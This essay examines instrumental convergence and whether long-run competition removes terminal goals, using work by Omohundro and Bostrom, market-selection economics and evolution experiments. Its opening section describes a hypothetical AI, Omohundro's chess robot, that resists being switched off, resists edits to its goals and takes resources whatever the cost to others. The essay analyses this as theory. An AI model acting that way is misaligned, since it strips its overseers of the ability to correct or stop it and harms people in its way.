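# Instrumental convergence and whether long-run competition selects against terminal goals

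## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different aims will share many intermediate aims, such as survival and gathering resources. It grew out of work on advanced artificial intelligence, though much of the reasoning also applies to people. A few writers, including the computer scientist Anthony Berglas and the philosopher Nick Land, extend this thesis. They argue that if survival and resources help with nearly everything, agents that pursue only survival, resources and intelligence should outgrow agents that also spend effort on something else. Over a long enough competition, the agents with other aims would disappear.

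### Terminal and instrumental goals

A terminal goal, or final goal, is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants only because it helps towards something else. For example, a woman drives to an office every morning to earn a salary, and saves part of it to buy a small boat. She wants the boat because she likes sailing, which serves no further purpose for her. Sailing is her terminal goal and the rest is instrumental. If a relative gave her the boat, she would lose one of her reasons for going to the office, but she would still want to sail.

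The same goal can be both instrumental and terminal. Most people would try to stay alive to finish what they are doing, and most also place some value on being alive for its own sake. The selection argument depends on distinguishing these two attitudes, which is hard for an outside observer to do.

### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's two theses

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show "drives", by which he meant tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture on the paper, used the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. If it is sufficiently capable, the robot will try to stop anyone from turning it off, because being turned off would end its chess playing. It will try to get more matter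 and energy because they would let it play more or better chess, and nothing in its goal makes it care whom it hurts in the process. It will also try to understand and improve itself, and to clarify its goals. The robot will do these things even if nobody builds in a desire to survive or to own property.

Four years later the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, stated two theses that people often run together. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any terminal goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. On that definition there is no contradiction in a brilliant agent that wants only to count the grains of sand on one beach. His instrumental convergence thesis is that certain instrumental goals raise the chance of success for a wide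 range of terminal goals in a wide range of situations, so that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists five:

- Self-preservation: an agent that still exists next year can still work on its goal next year.
- Goal-content integrity, which means keeping one's terminal goals unchanged. In the example from *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), the chess robot would resist an edit that made it want to play checkers too, because it would then play less chess.
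- Cognitive enhancement: better reasoning leads to better decisions about almost anything.
- Technological perfection: better technology turns the same inputs into more of whatever the agent values.
- Resource acquisition: space, time, matter and energy are useful for nearly every project.

Bostrom attaches exceptions to most of these. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own. An agent's need for intelligence can also fall, as with the sea squirt larva, which swims about until it finds a rock, fixes itself there permanently, and then digests part of its brain. Bostrom's strongest case for unlimited resource acquisition concerns a singleton, a single decision-maker with no serious rivals. The selection argument is instead about agents of similar power, and among these, he writes, strategic considerations complicate the picture in ways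 nobody fully understands.

The first attempt at a formal proof, *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016), has the same gap. It models the plans of one agent, with no population in which some agents multiply faster than others. The agent lives in a universe of separate regions and cares about the final state of some of them. Extra resources can widen its choice of actions but never narrow it, so the agent has no reason to refuse them unless its own goal gives it one. Anything it does in a region it is indifferent to is purely instrumental and serves only to collect resources for use elsewhere. This result gives Omohundro's point about resources firmer support.

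### From what is possible to what survives

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which minds could exist. According to *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, for any goal that is feasible to compute, there is at least one possible agent that pursues it. The article contrasts this with "inevitabilist" views, such as the view that any AI, however it is built, will end up with its own survival as its only final goal.

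The selection argument can reach nearly the same conclusion without requiring any agent to reflect on its goal and drop it. Agents whose goals put them at a competitive disadvantage keep those goals but become rare. A person can therefore fully accept orthogonality and still think that competition will leave only a narrow range of goals in existence. Bostrom allows for a small case of this when he remarks that an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

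Written out, the argument has five premises:

1. Agents vary in their goals.
2. Goals pass from an agent to its copies and successors, and to its own later self.
3. Acting on a terminal goal uses resources that the agent could have put into growth.
4. Resources drive growth, so an agent with more to invest expands or copies itself faster.
5. Competition lasts long enough for the differences to add up.

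If all five hold, agents that spend the least on anything except growth end up with almost everything.

Most of this is ordinary evolutionary theory applied to goals instead of physical traits. The biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's mechanism to three principles: individuals differ, the differences affect their rates of survival and reproduction, and offspring resemble their parents in this respect. Biologists shorten these to variation, differences in fitness, and inheritance. Lewontin stressed that the mechanism needs little else. It can work on molecules, cells or whole populations, and traits can be inherited through culture as well as genes. Resources do not have to be scarce. If two strains of bacteria have more broth than they can use, selection still favors the one that divides faster.

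The philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, loosened the inheritance condition further, requiring only that parents and offspring be more alike than individuals picked at random from the two generations. Selection can therefore act on goals even when a lineage passes them on with some errors.

A type's fitness depends on its environment. Lewontin describes test-tube experiments by Sol Spiegelman and colleagues in which strands of RNA copied themselves. When the mixture contained a chemical that hindered copying, the original strand doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage. The growth an agent gives up by holding or acting on a goal can likewise fall to zero when the environment changes. Omohundro makes the related point that markets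 and evolution put pressure on a behaviour only while competitors are exploiting it. Selection therefore does not act against a taste for sailing where no rival can exploit it.

### The arithmetic of shares

How large does the cost have to be? Suppose two types of agent hold resources N1 and N2, which grow at constant rates g1 and g2. Each holding grows exponentially, and when one is divided by the other the two rates combine into a single difference:

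ln(N1/N2) at time t = ln(N1/N2) at the start + (g1 − g2) × t

The logarithm of the ratio changes by g1 − g2 per unit of time, so the overall level of growth doesn't affect it. The effect of the starting ratio also becomes negligible once enough time has passed.

Suppose resources return 5 per cent a year, compounded continuously. One group of agents reinvests everything, while the other spends a fifth of its returns on things it values and so grows at 4 per cent. If the reinvestors begin with only 1 per cent of all resources, they hold half after about 460 years and 99 per cent after about 920. If the gap in growth rates were a tenth of a percentage point, reaching 99 per cent would take about 9,200 years. A smaller gap only delays the takeover, which is why the argument appeals to people who think about very long futures.

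Biological gaps can be much wider. In an example from Godfrey-Smith, individuals of one type split in two every day and those of another type every second day. Each parent leaves the same number of offspring, yet the ratio of fast to slow doubles every two days. Lewontin cites a plant, Oenothera, in which pollen carrying one version of a gene fertilises 2.7 times as successfully as pollen carrying the other. If nothing opposes it, selection that strong cuts the less successful version to a tenth of its frequency in 2.3 generations.

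The formula describes shares, and a group's share can shrink while its wealth grows. In the example with the 5 per cent return, the spenders get richer every year even as their share falls towards zero. They disappear only if something caps the total or the winners take their wealth.

The gap must also persist. If a type does better as it becomes rarer, the two types can settle into a stable mixture, and Lewontin predicts the loss of the weaker gene only where there is no such effect. The comparison also assumes that the agents are otherwise equally able. An agent that earns 6.5 per cent and spends a fifth of it still grows at 5.2 per cent, and outgrows a rival that earns 5 per cent and spends none of it. Orthogonality helps the argument somewhat, because if any ability can go with any goal, there could be an equally able rival that spends nothing. It doesn't show that anyone will build that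 rival or that evolution will produce it.

### A goal that serves nothing

As defined above, an instrumental goal is one that an agent has for the sake of something else. An agent with only instrumental goals would be like a woman who drives to work for the salary but wants the salary for no purpose, not even the pleasure of having it. So the claim people sometimes make, that the winners will have only instrumental goals, cannot be right as it stands. There are two ways to repair it, and they describe very different creatures.

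One way to repair the argument is to say that the winner wants power, survival or growth as an end. This agent, a power-maximiser, still has a terminal goal, which used to be only a means. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) calls value systems of this sort "locusts". Agents with these values want to grow and consume resources as fast as possible, for no further reason.

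The other way to repair the argument is to drop the goals. Spiegelman's RNA came to dominate its test tube without having any goals, and a more complicated system could in principle do the same by following routines that happen to produce growth, without representing any goal. This is harder to believe of an agent that makes long plans in unfamiliar surroundings than of a molecule, because a planner needs some way to rank plans, and ranking them by expected growth looks very much like having growth as a goal. The two repairs still imply different behaviour when circumstances change. A system that has growth as a goal will look for a new route when the old one closes, whereas one that only follows routines will carry on with behaviour that no longer produces growth.

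### Loss, replacement and postponement

Three different conclusions tend to travel under the one argument.

The loss claim is that competition removes terminal goals from the surviving agents. Taken literally, it fits only agents that act purely from routine. If the claim is true, a population in a long competition should contain fewer and fewer agents that steer towards any outcome, and if the competition stopped, the survivors would have no goal to use their accumulated resources for.

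According to the replacement claim, the survivors value power, survival or intelligence as ends in themselves. If so, we would expect them to keep expanding after their last rival has gone, and to turn down bargains that other agents would welcome. Carlsmith imagines a race to colonise galaxies in which burning a whole galaxy lets a racer travel 1 per cent faster to the next. A utilitarian and an agent that wants paperclips would both hate to waste a galaxy this way, so they could agree to stop. A locust has no reason to agree, because it wants to burn galaxies.

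The postponement claim is that terminal goals survive but competition never leaves any resources to use on them. It rests on the assumption that an agent with one set of values can copy whatever strategy works for agents with other values, which Carlsmith, following the AI researcher Paul Christiano, calls the strategy-stealing assumption. The utilitarian and the paperclip-maker gather resources in the same way and differ only in what they finally do with them. If this is right, the survivors should have varied values but behave alike under pressure, pursue their different goals as soon as they are safe, and be willing to accept an enforceable truce immediately. While the pressure lasts, an outsider would have trouble telling them from locusts. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* describes a traveller who finds giant pipes and superconducting cables on a distant planet. The traveller can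 infer that someone built them for a purpose, but not whether it was to make cars or computers.

The share formula shows where these claims differ. An agent that postpones using any resources for its goal grows as fast as a power-maximiser of equal ability, so g1 − g2 is zero, the ratio between them stays constant, and competition never removes the goal, however long it lasts. For the loss or replacement claim to follow, merely holding a terminal goal must slow an agent's growth, even if the agent never acts on it. One possible reason, which Carlsmith points out, is that an agent that cares what its successors want has to use resources to check them, while an agent that does not care can save those resources. Another, which Bostrom mentions, is that a goal takes up memory. If some part of the goal takes a lot of resources to store and is unlikely ever to affect a decision, the agent itself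 has an instrumental reason to delete that part.

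## Market competition and owners who want something other than profit, from 1950

By 1950 economists had a similar argument, about firms instead of agents and profit instead of growth. Textbook theory assumes that firms maximise profit. Critics objected that managers lack both the information and the tools to calculate how, and that many owners also want other things, such as an easy life or jobs for their relatives. Several economists answered that this hardly matters, because competition removes firms that stray too far from maximising profit.

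Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, quote three early versions of the argument they call the market selection hypothesis. Armen Alchian wrote in 1950 that firms survive if they make positive profits, whatever their reasoning or motives. On his account, a firm has to beat only its actual rivals, just as the fastest runner wins a race in which everybody loafs. Enke argued a year later that where firms compete actively, the long-run survivors will be those that come close to the highest profit available. Milton Friedman's 1953 version became the best known. He argued that a firm that happens to act in a way that maximises returns prospers and gains the means to expand, while any other firm loses resources and lasts only if outsiders supply more. He concluded that economists may treat firms as if they maximised profit.

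The hypothesis is about how a firm earns its money, not what the owner does with it. A woman who lives for sailing can own a bakery that maximises profit. She loses profit if she pursues her goal inside the business, for example by closing the shop on every windy day. Even then, under Alchian's version, her business can survive as long as her rivals are no better run.

Her sailing also puts the bakery at a disadvantage if it needs the money she takes out. Sidney Winter and Richard Nelson modelled this in work published between 1964 and 1982. In their model, prices are fixed, every firm has access to the same technology, and firms expand using the earnings they keep. Profit-maximisers keep the most, grow fastest and come to dominate, as in the arithmetic of shares. But prices in a real market depend on how much capital each firm has. Blume and Easley showed in 2002 that the ranking of firms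 by profitability can then change as capital moves between them. The process need not settle down, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones. Schaffer showed in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* that a firm with market power may outlast profit-maximisers by giving up some of its own profit to reduce theirs by more.

### Why firms that maximise profit fail

In *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, Dutta and Radner (1999) modelled firms that have uncertain earnings and can go bankrupt. Each firm starts with a reserve of capital. Its earnings over each short interval vary randomly around an average, and its manager decides how much to pay out. If the reserve reaches zero, the firm fails permanently. They defined profit as the expected sum of all payouts, discounted at the market rate of interest. They rejected total earnings as the measure because a manager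 who maximised earnings would never pay anything out.

A profit-maximising manager must choose between paying out a pound today and keeping it as insurance against losses. The larger the reserve, the less protection another pound adds. At some level, b*, a pound kept is worth exactly as much as a pound paid out. The manager pays out anything beyond that level, so the reserve never rises above b*. A long enough run of losses can wipe out a reserve of that size, and over unlimited time such a run is practically certain to occur. Dutta and Radner prove that the firm fails with probability one and that its expected lifetime is finite, however much capital it began with.

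Other policies do better. Suppose the firm earns m a year on average with variance s, starts with a reserve of y, and pays out a fixed amount w that is smaller than m. The chance that it never fails is

1 − exp(−2(m − w)y / s)

Suppose a firm starts with £10 million and earns £1 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of £2 million. The firm has a 92 per cent chance of never going bankrupt if its owner takes out £500,000 a year for ever, and a 99.3 per cent chance if the owner takes out nothing.

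Dutta and Radner find that investors will fund firms that do not maximise profit, provided firms differ in productivity. The least productive firms that get funding have to maximise profit to match the market rate of return. A more productive firm can match it and still have a surplus, which the manager may leave in the firm's reserve. Competition forces every funded firm to maximise profit only if competitors can copy the best technology instantly and without limit. If new firms enter every year, some of each year's entrants will never fail, so the number of such firms keeps growing, while the number of surviving profit-maximisers levels off on average. The profit-maximisers' share of all firms therefore falls towards zero.

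An owner can spend a firm's earnings on other purposes and still be likely to survive. The owner in the example draws half the firm's average earnings forever and very probably survives too. The manager who best serves investors' desire for payouts does lose the firm, which seems to support the argument that competition removes agents with outside purposes. But that manager fails because the reserve is never allowed to grow past a ceiling, and an owner can avoid that policy without giving up spending.

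The result is also based on counting firms, so little can be inferred from it about wealth. Dutta and Radner mention a related model by Dutta and Sundaram (1992) in which most firms aim at survival, but the few remaining profit-maximisers hold most of the wealth. Dutta and Radner also leave out takeovers. A buyer could acquire a firm with an oversized reserve and pay the reserve out, and this threat would limit hoarding somewhat.

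### The most patient household ends up with the capital

Firms get their capital from investors, so a badly run firm can last if its investors are willing and able to keep funding it. Blume and Easley point out that the firm's survival then depends on which investors survive.

Frank Ramsey conjectured that if households differ in patience, the patient ones will eventually own all the capital and the rest none. *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (Becker 1980) derives this outcome in a growth model. Patience here means the discount factor, the weight a household gives to a benefit one period later relative to the same benefit now. A household with a discount factor of 0.99 adds to its wealth whenever capital returns more than about 1.01 per cent a period, because 0.99 × 1.0101 is roughly 1. A household with a discount factor of 0.98 needs about 2.04 per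 cent.

While the return on capital is above 2.04 per cent, both households save. As capital builds up, the return falls, and once it drops below 2.04 per cent the less patient household starts spending its savings. The other keeps saving until the return reaches 1.01 per cent. Mitra and Sorger, in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, confirmed the conjecture for an economy with one good and no borrowing. On every equilibrium path, the most patient household owns all the capital after some finite time.

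The losers in this model can still spend their wages, and they keep their future wages because they can't borrow against them. Once the return has fallen to the level that matches the winner's patience, the winner has no reason to accumulate more and spends the income from its capital.

Many economists find it too stark to predict that the most patient households will end up with everything. Hayashi, an economist at the University of Glasgow, calls this an uneasy implication of the standard model and considers what happens when patience can change. Bouché and Pakhnin, in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, keep patience fixed but let new households enter with no wealth. In some of these economies the most patient households still end up with everything, while in others less patient households keep some capital permanently.

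### Why a trader's tastes drop out

Investors differ in their beliefs as well as their patience. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, and Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, worked out which investors survive when both differ. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, give a simple version of the derivation.

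A fixed number of immortal traders exchange a single good. In each period one of several states of the world occurs, such as rain or drought, and every trader receives some of the good. The result depends on complete markets, in which traders can buy a claim for any possible future event that pays only if that event happens. It also depends on the total supply of the good always staying between a fixed minimum and maximum.

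Trader i gets utility u_i(c) from consuming an amount c of the good, has a discount factor β_i, and assigns probability p_i to a given history of events. The trader's marginal utility u_i′(c), the extra utility from consuming a little more, rises without limit as consumption falls towards zero.

When markets are complete, traders keep exchanging claims until no further trade would benefit both sides. For every trader, at each date t and after each possible history, this implies

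λ_i × β_i^t × p_i × u_i′(c_i) = η

Here λ_i is a constant that depends on the trader's initial wealth, and η is the value of one more unit of the good at that date and after that history. It is the same for everyone, because two traders who valued the unit differently would have traded. Setting the expressions for traders 1 and 2 equal and rearranging gives

u_2′(c_2) / u_1′(c_1) = (λ_1/λ_2) × (β_1/β_2)^t × (p_1/p_2)

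Now suppose the two traders have the same beliefs and trader 1 is more patient. The right-hand side then grows without limit, so on the left either trader 2's marginal utility must rise without limit or trader 1's must fall to zero. Trader 1's cannot fall to zero, because total supply has a maximum and nobody can consume more than that. Trader 2's marginal utility must therefore rise without limit, which means trader 2's consumption shrinks to zero.

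The utility functions appear only on the left, and they affect how quickly the losing trader declines but not which trader loses. A trader's survival depends only on patience and accurate beliefs, regardless of whether the trader wants the good for banquets or to burn as an offering, or is bold or timid about risk.

Blume and Easley combine these two in a survival index. If the states in different periods are independent draws from fixed probabilities, trader i's index is

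log β_i − I_i

where I_i measures how far the trader's probabilities are from the true ones (the Kullback-Leibler distance, which is zero if they are correct). Any trader whose index is below the highest one in the market vanishes.

With logarithmic utility, marginal utility is 1/c, so the left-hand side becomes the ratio of trader 1's consumption to trader 2's. Suppose the traders start with equal consumption, hold the same beliefs and have discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98. After t periods the ratio is (0.99/0.98)^t, which reaches 10 to 1 after about 227 periods and 1,000 to 1 after about 680. Greater patience can also make up for less accurate beliefs. If the states are the two sides of a fair coin, trader 1 could believe that heads comes up 57 per cent of the time and still drive out a trader 2 who knows the truth, but would lose if the believed figure were 58 per cent.

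A trader can lose out in the long run even if its disadvantage shrinks over time. Blume and Easley compare traders who are equally patient and all learn the true probabilities from experience, but some have more unknown quantities to estimate. These traders learn more slowly, and although their beliefs also converge on the truth, their share of wealth falls toward zero. If one trader has a single extra quantity to estimate, the ratio between the two traders' wealth grows roughly with the square root of the number of periods, so it takes something like a million periods to reach 1,000 to 1. By the same logic, an agent whose terminal goal puts it at a small disadvantage that shrinks each year could still lose to an agent without that disadvantage, if the shrinking is slow enough.

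The survival result counts against the loss claim, because every trader in the model wants to consume and the winners do consume. With logarithmic utility, a trader spends the fraction 1 − β of their wealth in every period. The winner in the example spends 1 per cent and the loser 2 per cent. A newcomer with a discount factor of 0.999 would displace the winner and spend only 0.1 per cent. Competition among ever more patient traders can therefore push the rate of spending as close to zero as one likes, which resembles the postponement claim.

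Nobody in this economy can store or invest the good, so traders consume the whole supply in each period, and patience affects only who consumes it. The model also doesn't specify what a patient trader is patient for, and later defenders of terminal goals rely on this gap.

### When savings rates are fixed

Blume and Easley's earlier model, from 1992, gives a different result about risk. As Sandroni summarises it, all traders save the same share of their wealth, and those who maximise the expected logarithm of next period's outcome end up with all the wealth. In repeated betting this policy is called the Kelly rule, and a bettor who follows it divides the stake among the possible outcomes in proportion to their probabilities.

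For example, suppose a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time and a correct bet pays double the stake. A Kelly bettor puts 60 per cent of her money on heads and 40 per cent on tails. Her wealth rises by a fifth after heads and falls by a fifth after tails. Over many rounds, it grows by about 2 per cent a round. A gambler who wants the highest expected wealth bets everything on heads every time. His average return is 20 per cent a round, but he loses everything the first time the coin lands tails, and his chance of still having money after 20 rounds is about 1 in 27,000.

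Attitudes to risk affect survival in this model. A trader who invests rationally, given their own preferences, can lose everything to one who follows a rule that no rational preferences would produce. If nobody follows the logarithmic rule, traders with inaccurate beliefs may survive. Sandroni changed one assumption by letting traders choose how much to save. Among equally patient traders, those with accurate beliefs then end up with the wealth. A trader whose caution lowers their returns can make up for it by saving more, which a fixed savings rate rules out.

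Blume and Easley compare rules for saving and investing to phenotypes, the visible traits on which natural selection acts. A trader's preferences matter only through the behaviour they produce, so two traders with opposite goals but identical savings and investments have the same prospects.

### Where the survival result fails

The selection argument is usually about resources that grow, but the survival result assumes that they don't. When total supply grows without limit, the shape of a trader's utility function affects survival again. Blume and Easley consider utility of the form c^δ/δ, where a higher δ means that marginal utility falls more slowly as consumption rises. They find that growth adds a term to each trader's survival index, equal to δ multiplied by the growth rate of the economy.

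Suppose the trader with the discount factor of 0.99 has logarithmic utility (δ = 0) and the trader with 0.98 has square-root utility (δ = 0.5). The first trader wins in an economy of constant size. If the economy grows by 3 per cent a period, the second trader's index rises by about 0.015, which is more than the gap of 0.010 between them. The second trader's share of consumption then tends towards 100 per cent, despite that trader being less patient, while the first trader's consumption still grows by about 2.5 per cent a period.

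Blume and Easley stress that this does not depend on risk, because the same thing happens in an economy without any. Traders whose marginal utility falls slowly are more willing to wait for a future in which they will be rich, so the content of a goal can affect survival. For an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible, a thousandth factory is nearly as useful as the first. It therefore gives up little by waiting until it can build more factories, while an agent that wants one good boat has less reason to wait.

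Tastes also matter when markets are incomplete. In an example from Blume and Easley, two equally patient investors buy the same asset. One knows that it doubles their money, while the other wrongly believes that it triples it. The optimist saves more because he expects a higher return, and the market has no claim through which the better-informed investor could bet against him. Her share of their joint wealth falls from a half to under 2 per cent in ten periods. This happens because their utility function makes them save more when they expect a higher return. With logarithmic utility, the optimist would save the same share of his wealth as she does, and his mistake would gain him nothing. In another example, from Beker and Chattopadhyay (2006), a patient investor with correct beliefs loses out in a market that offers only money and one risky asset.

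Noise traders, investors who act on information that has no bearing on an asset's value, are a more contested exception. J. Bradford De Long and colleagues argued in 1991 that such traders could come to dominate a market because overconfidence leads them to underestimate risk, so they take more of it and earn higher returns on average. De Long and colleagues accepted that a typical noise trader will eventually fall behind, but thought a lucky few would grow rich fast enough to raise the group's share of total wealth.

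Blume and Easley make two objections to the 1991 model by De Long and colleagues. First, the traders in the model have no influence on prices. In a real market, rich noise traders would push prices towards their own mistaken beliefs, and better-informed investors might be able to profit from this. Second, if the number of noise traders is finite, every one's luck eventually runs out and the group's share goes to zero. De Long and colleagues got the opposite result by letting the number of traders become infinite before looking at the long run. This second objection is convincing for a fixed group of traders.

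A trait sometimes survives because it no longer affects anything. Condie (2008) studied traders who dislike unknown odds and judge each investment by the worst probabilities they consider possible. If the economy as a whole carries no risk, these traders can survive alongside well-informed ordinary investors, but they don't affect prices. If the economy does carry risk, and the true probabilities lie well within the range these traders consider possible, they vanish. A terminal goal that an agent never acts on may survive for a similar reason.

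More recently, researchers have looked for conditions under which differences persist. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* extends the models of Sandroni and of Blume and Easley to traders who adjust their beliefs towards a market consensus, though not fully rationally. Different beliefs can then coexist in the long run, and prices can be more accurate than the best individual trader. In *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015) ask whether people with differing beliefs should be free to make every possible trade. They describe circumstances in which borrowing limits or transaction costs would make society better off. Such rules also change who survives, so the result of selection in a market depends partly on which trades its participants allow.

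### Reproduction, force and production

No trader in these models reproduces. Blume and Easley warn that the comparison with biology becomes unclear once one looks for a counterpart to genetic transmission. Their traders live forever, and wealth moves between them.

Reproduction can reverse the result about risk. Imagine that each gambler who stakes everything on heads and wins divides the doubled stake between two copies, which then bet on separate coins. Losers die out, but the number of gamblers still grows by 20 per cent a round on average. A lineage that starts from one gambler has a one in three chance of lasting for ever, and a type with a hundred founders is almost certain to survive. If Kelly bettors divided their wealth among copies in the same way, their number would grow by only 4 per cent a round. So when agents can copy themselves and the copies face independent risks, the lucky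 few described by De Long and colleagues no longer die out as a group, but if all the copies bet on the same coin, the first tails kills them all.

The model also assumes that nobody takes goods by force or has to pay for protection. The impatient trader ends up with nothing by selling claims on the future, in trades that both sides wanted at the time. If a rich trader could seize a poor one's goods, a shrinking share might reach zero much sooner. A patient trader with large savings would also be a target, and would have to spend part of the return on guards. Patience could then be less of an advantage than the survival index suggests.

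Goals in these models also have no effect on production. The traders receive the good from outside, and in Dutta and Radner's model a firm's possible earnings depend on its capital, not on its manager's goals. In practice, a boat builder who loves sailing may earn more because she designs better boats than a rival who cares only about money. She may also earn less because she refuses to build ugly boats that sell.

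## What natural selection did with the goals of organisms

Unlike the traders in the market models, organisms reproduce, and biologists have followed some populations through tens of thousands of generations in the laboratory. In several experiments the population lost traits that did not help it reproduce, as the selection argument predicts. Animals with brains fit the argument less well, because they pursue many things besides reproduction for their own sake.

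### A virus that lost most of its genes

The best-known experiment used the RNA of Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria. Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967), in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, put this RNA in a tube with the raw materials for RNA and with replicase, the enzyme that copies it. After 20 minutes they moved 0.02 ml of the 0.25 ml mixture to a fresh tube, where copying continued, and they made 74 such transfers in all. The faster a strand was copied, the more copies of it were in each transfer. As copying sped up, they cut the time between transfers in stages to five minutes so that the fastest strands kept their advantage.

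After the fourth transfer, the RNA could no longer infect bacteria. By the 74th, it had lost 83 per cent of its length. The short strand made new RNA 2.6 times as fast by weight as the original, and because each copy was shorter, it produced about 15 times as many copies in the same time.

In the essay *Technology will destroy human nature*, Kaj Sotala uses this result as a warning about human values. He argues that technology keeps removing the constraints that made human traits useful, and that minds that shed those traits could outcompete minds that keep them. Sotala writes that the RNA shrank to 220 bases in 74 generations, and the 2019 review *Viruses and Evolution* gives almost the same figure. Both overstate the 1967 result. The full strand has 4,217 bases, so the 83 per cent loss found in 1967 leaves about 700. The 74 generations were transfers, each of which allowed several rounds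 of copying.

The genes that the RNA lost had been means of reproduction. Outside the laboratory, the virus needs a protein coat to travel between bacteria and must supply part of its own replicase. In the tube, the experimenters moved the RNA and supplied the replicase. The RNA kept the site that replicase recognises, because a strand without it leaves no copies. *Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems* points out that the RNA never copied itself, since the enzyme came from outside. Selection removed parts that took time to copy and were no longer useful. A goal that steers an agent's behaviour is different because it affects nearly everything the agent does, for better or worse.

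### Short and long programs in Tierra

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), the biologist Thomas Ray describes a similar test with computer programs. His system, Tierra, is a simulated computer in which programs compete for memory and processor time. Ray wrote an 80-instruction program that only copied itself, and placed it in a memory with room for 60,000 instructions. Whenever the memory was 80 per cent full, the system deleted programs, starting with those that were old or had made many errors. It also flipped bits at random, so some copies differed from their parents.

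Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. A single flipped bit could make a program treat a marker in its middle as the one at its end, so it measured itself as 45 instructions long and copied only those. Its offspring lacked the copying routine but could run the one in a neighbour's memory. Since they had less to copy, they multiplied faster than their hosts. Once hosts became scarce, most parasites could not find a copying routine and died off, and the hosts recovered.

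Short programs did well in these runs because Ray gave every program the same amount of processor time, whatever its length. Under rules of this kind, programs that could still copy themselves without help shrank to as few as 22 instructions. When Ray gave processor time in proportion to length, the programs stayed at 80-odd instructions for a long time, then jumped to between 400 and 800. When he favoured long programs, one run produced some with more than 23,000 instructions. Tierra therefore supports the claim that selection shortens programs when length slows their reproduction, and that extra code survives when it is useful or slows reproduction very little. This is narrower than the claim people usually draw from it. In a later paper, *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray reports that some programs evolved "unrolling the loop", a programmer's trick that repeats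 a group of instructions so that the program spends less time jumping back to the start.

### Functions that bacteria stopped using

Richard Lenski's long-term experiment with the gut bacterium *E. coli* helps distinguish two reasons a population might lose something. Lenski started 12 populations in 1988. Every day a researcher moves 1 per cent of each population into fresh liquid. In nearly all the populations, glucose is the only food in the liquid that the bacteria can use. The bacteria go through six to seven generations between moves.

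Within 2,000 generations, all 12 populations lost the ability to live on the sugar ribose. Mutants without this ability grew 1 to 2 per cent faster on glucose, and they arose unusually often, about once in 20,000 cell divisions. A line that starts as one cell in 20,000 and grows 1.5 per cent faster than the rest would make up half the population after about 950 generations.

Selection seems to have mattered less for most other foods. After 20,000 generations, Vaughn Cooper and Lenski measured how strongly the bacteria respired on many foods. They found losses in one population after another, soon after the largest gains on glucose. *The problem of mediocre generalists* explains that this pattern is expected if the mutations that helped the bacteria on glucose made them worse at using other foods.

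Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, found a fault in the test, which also showed the bacteria getting worse on glucose even though they had become about 70 per cent better at competing for it. Leiby and Marx measured growth instead. After 20,000 generations, the evolved strains grew faster than their ancestor in 165 combinations of strain and food, and more slowly in 99. After 50,000 generations, they grew faster in 119 and more slowly in 167.

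Most of the losses came from strains with faulty DNA repair, which mutate up to about 100 times as often as the others. At 50,000 generations these strains had 39 gains and 115 losses, while strains with normal repair had 80 gains and 52 losses. Leiby and Marx conclude that unused functions decayed mainly because selection did not remove the mutations that damaged them, and that keeping the functions had reduced the bacteria's fitness very little.

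A terminal goal that an agent holds but doesn't act on could disappear because it slows the agent's growth, as the ribose genes did, or because copying errors build up in it. The share formula covers only the slower growth. If holding the goal doesn't slow growth, its survival depends on how accurately agents copy it, and bacteria with ordinary DNA repair kept or improved most of their unused functions over two decades.

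Selection for fast growth didn't always leave a single type either. One of the 12 populations split into two. Cells of the first type grow fast on glucose, but many burst after it runs out. Cells of the second type grow more slowly on glucose and feed on the remains of the burst cells. The two types have lived together for more than 40,000 generations because each does better when it is rare.

### Animals that want food and sex

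Animals with brains want things in the sense that a planning agent does, unlike RNA, Tierran programs and bacteria. They want food, warmth, sex, status and the safety of their young. If selection left only the pursuit of copies, they should want only descendants. People want these things even when they know that no descendants will result. A couple using contraception still want sex, and a man who knows that his diet cola contains no calories may still enjoy the sweetness.

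The psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides describe organisms as executors of adaptations, not maximisers of fitness. People who liked sweet fruit left more descendants than people who didn't, so people today like sweet things. Nobody had to know why sweetness was good for them. The taste spread because it raised fitness, but people who have it want sweetness for its own sake, as a terminal goal.

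Nick Land later claimed that nature makes ends only out of means, and the origin of these drives partly supports his claim. Food and sex were means of leaving descendants, and animals came to want them as ends. But an animal that wants something as an end keeps wanting it even where it is no longer useful.

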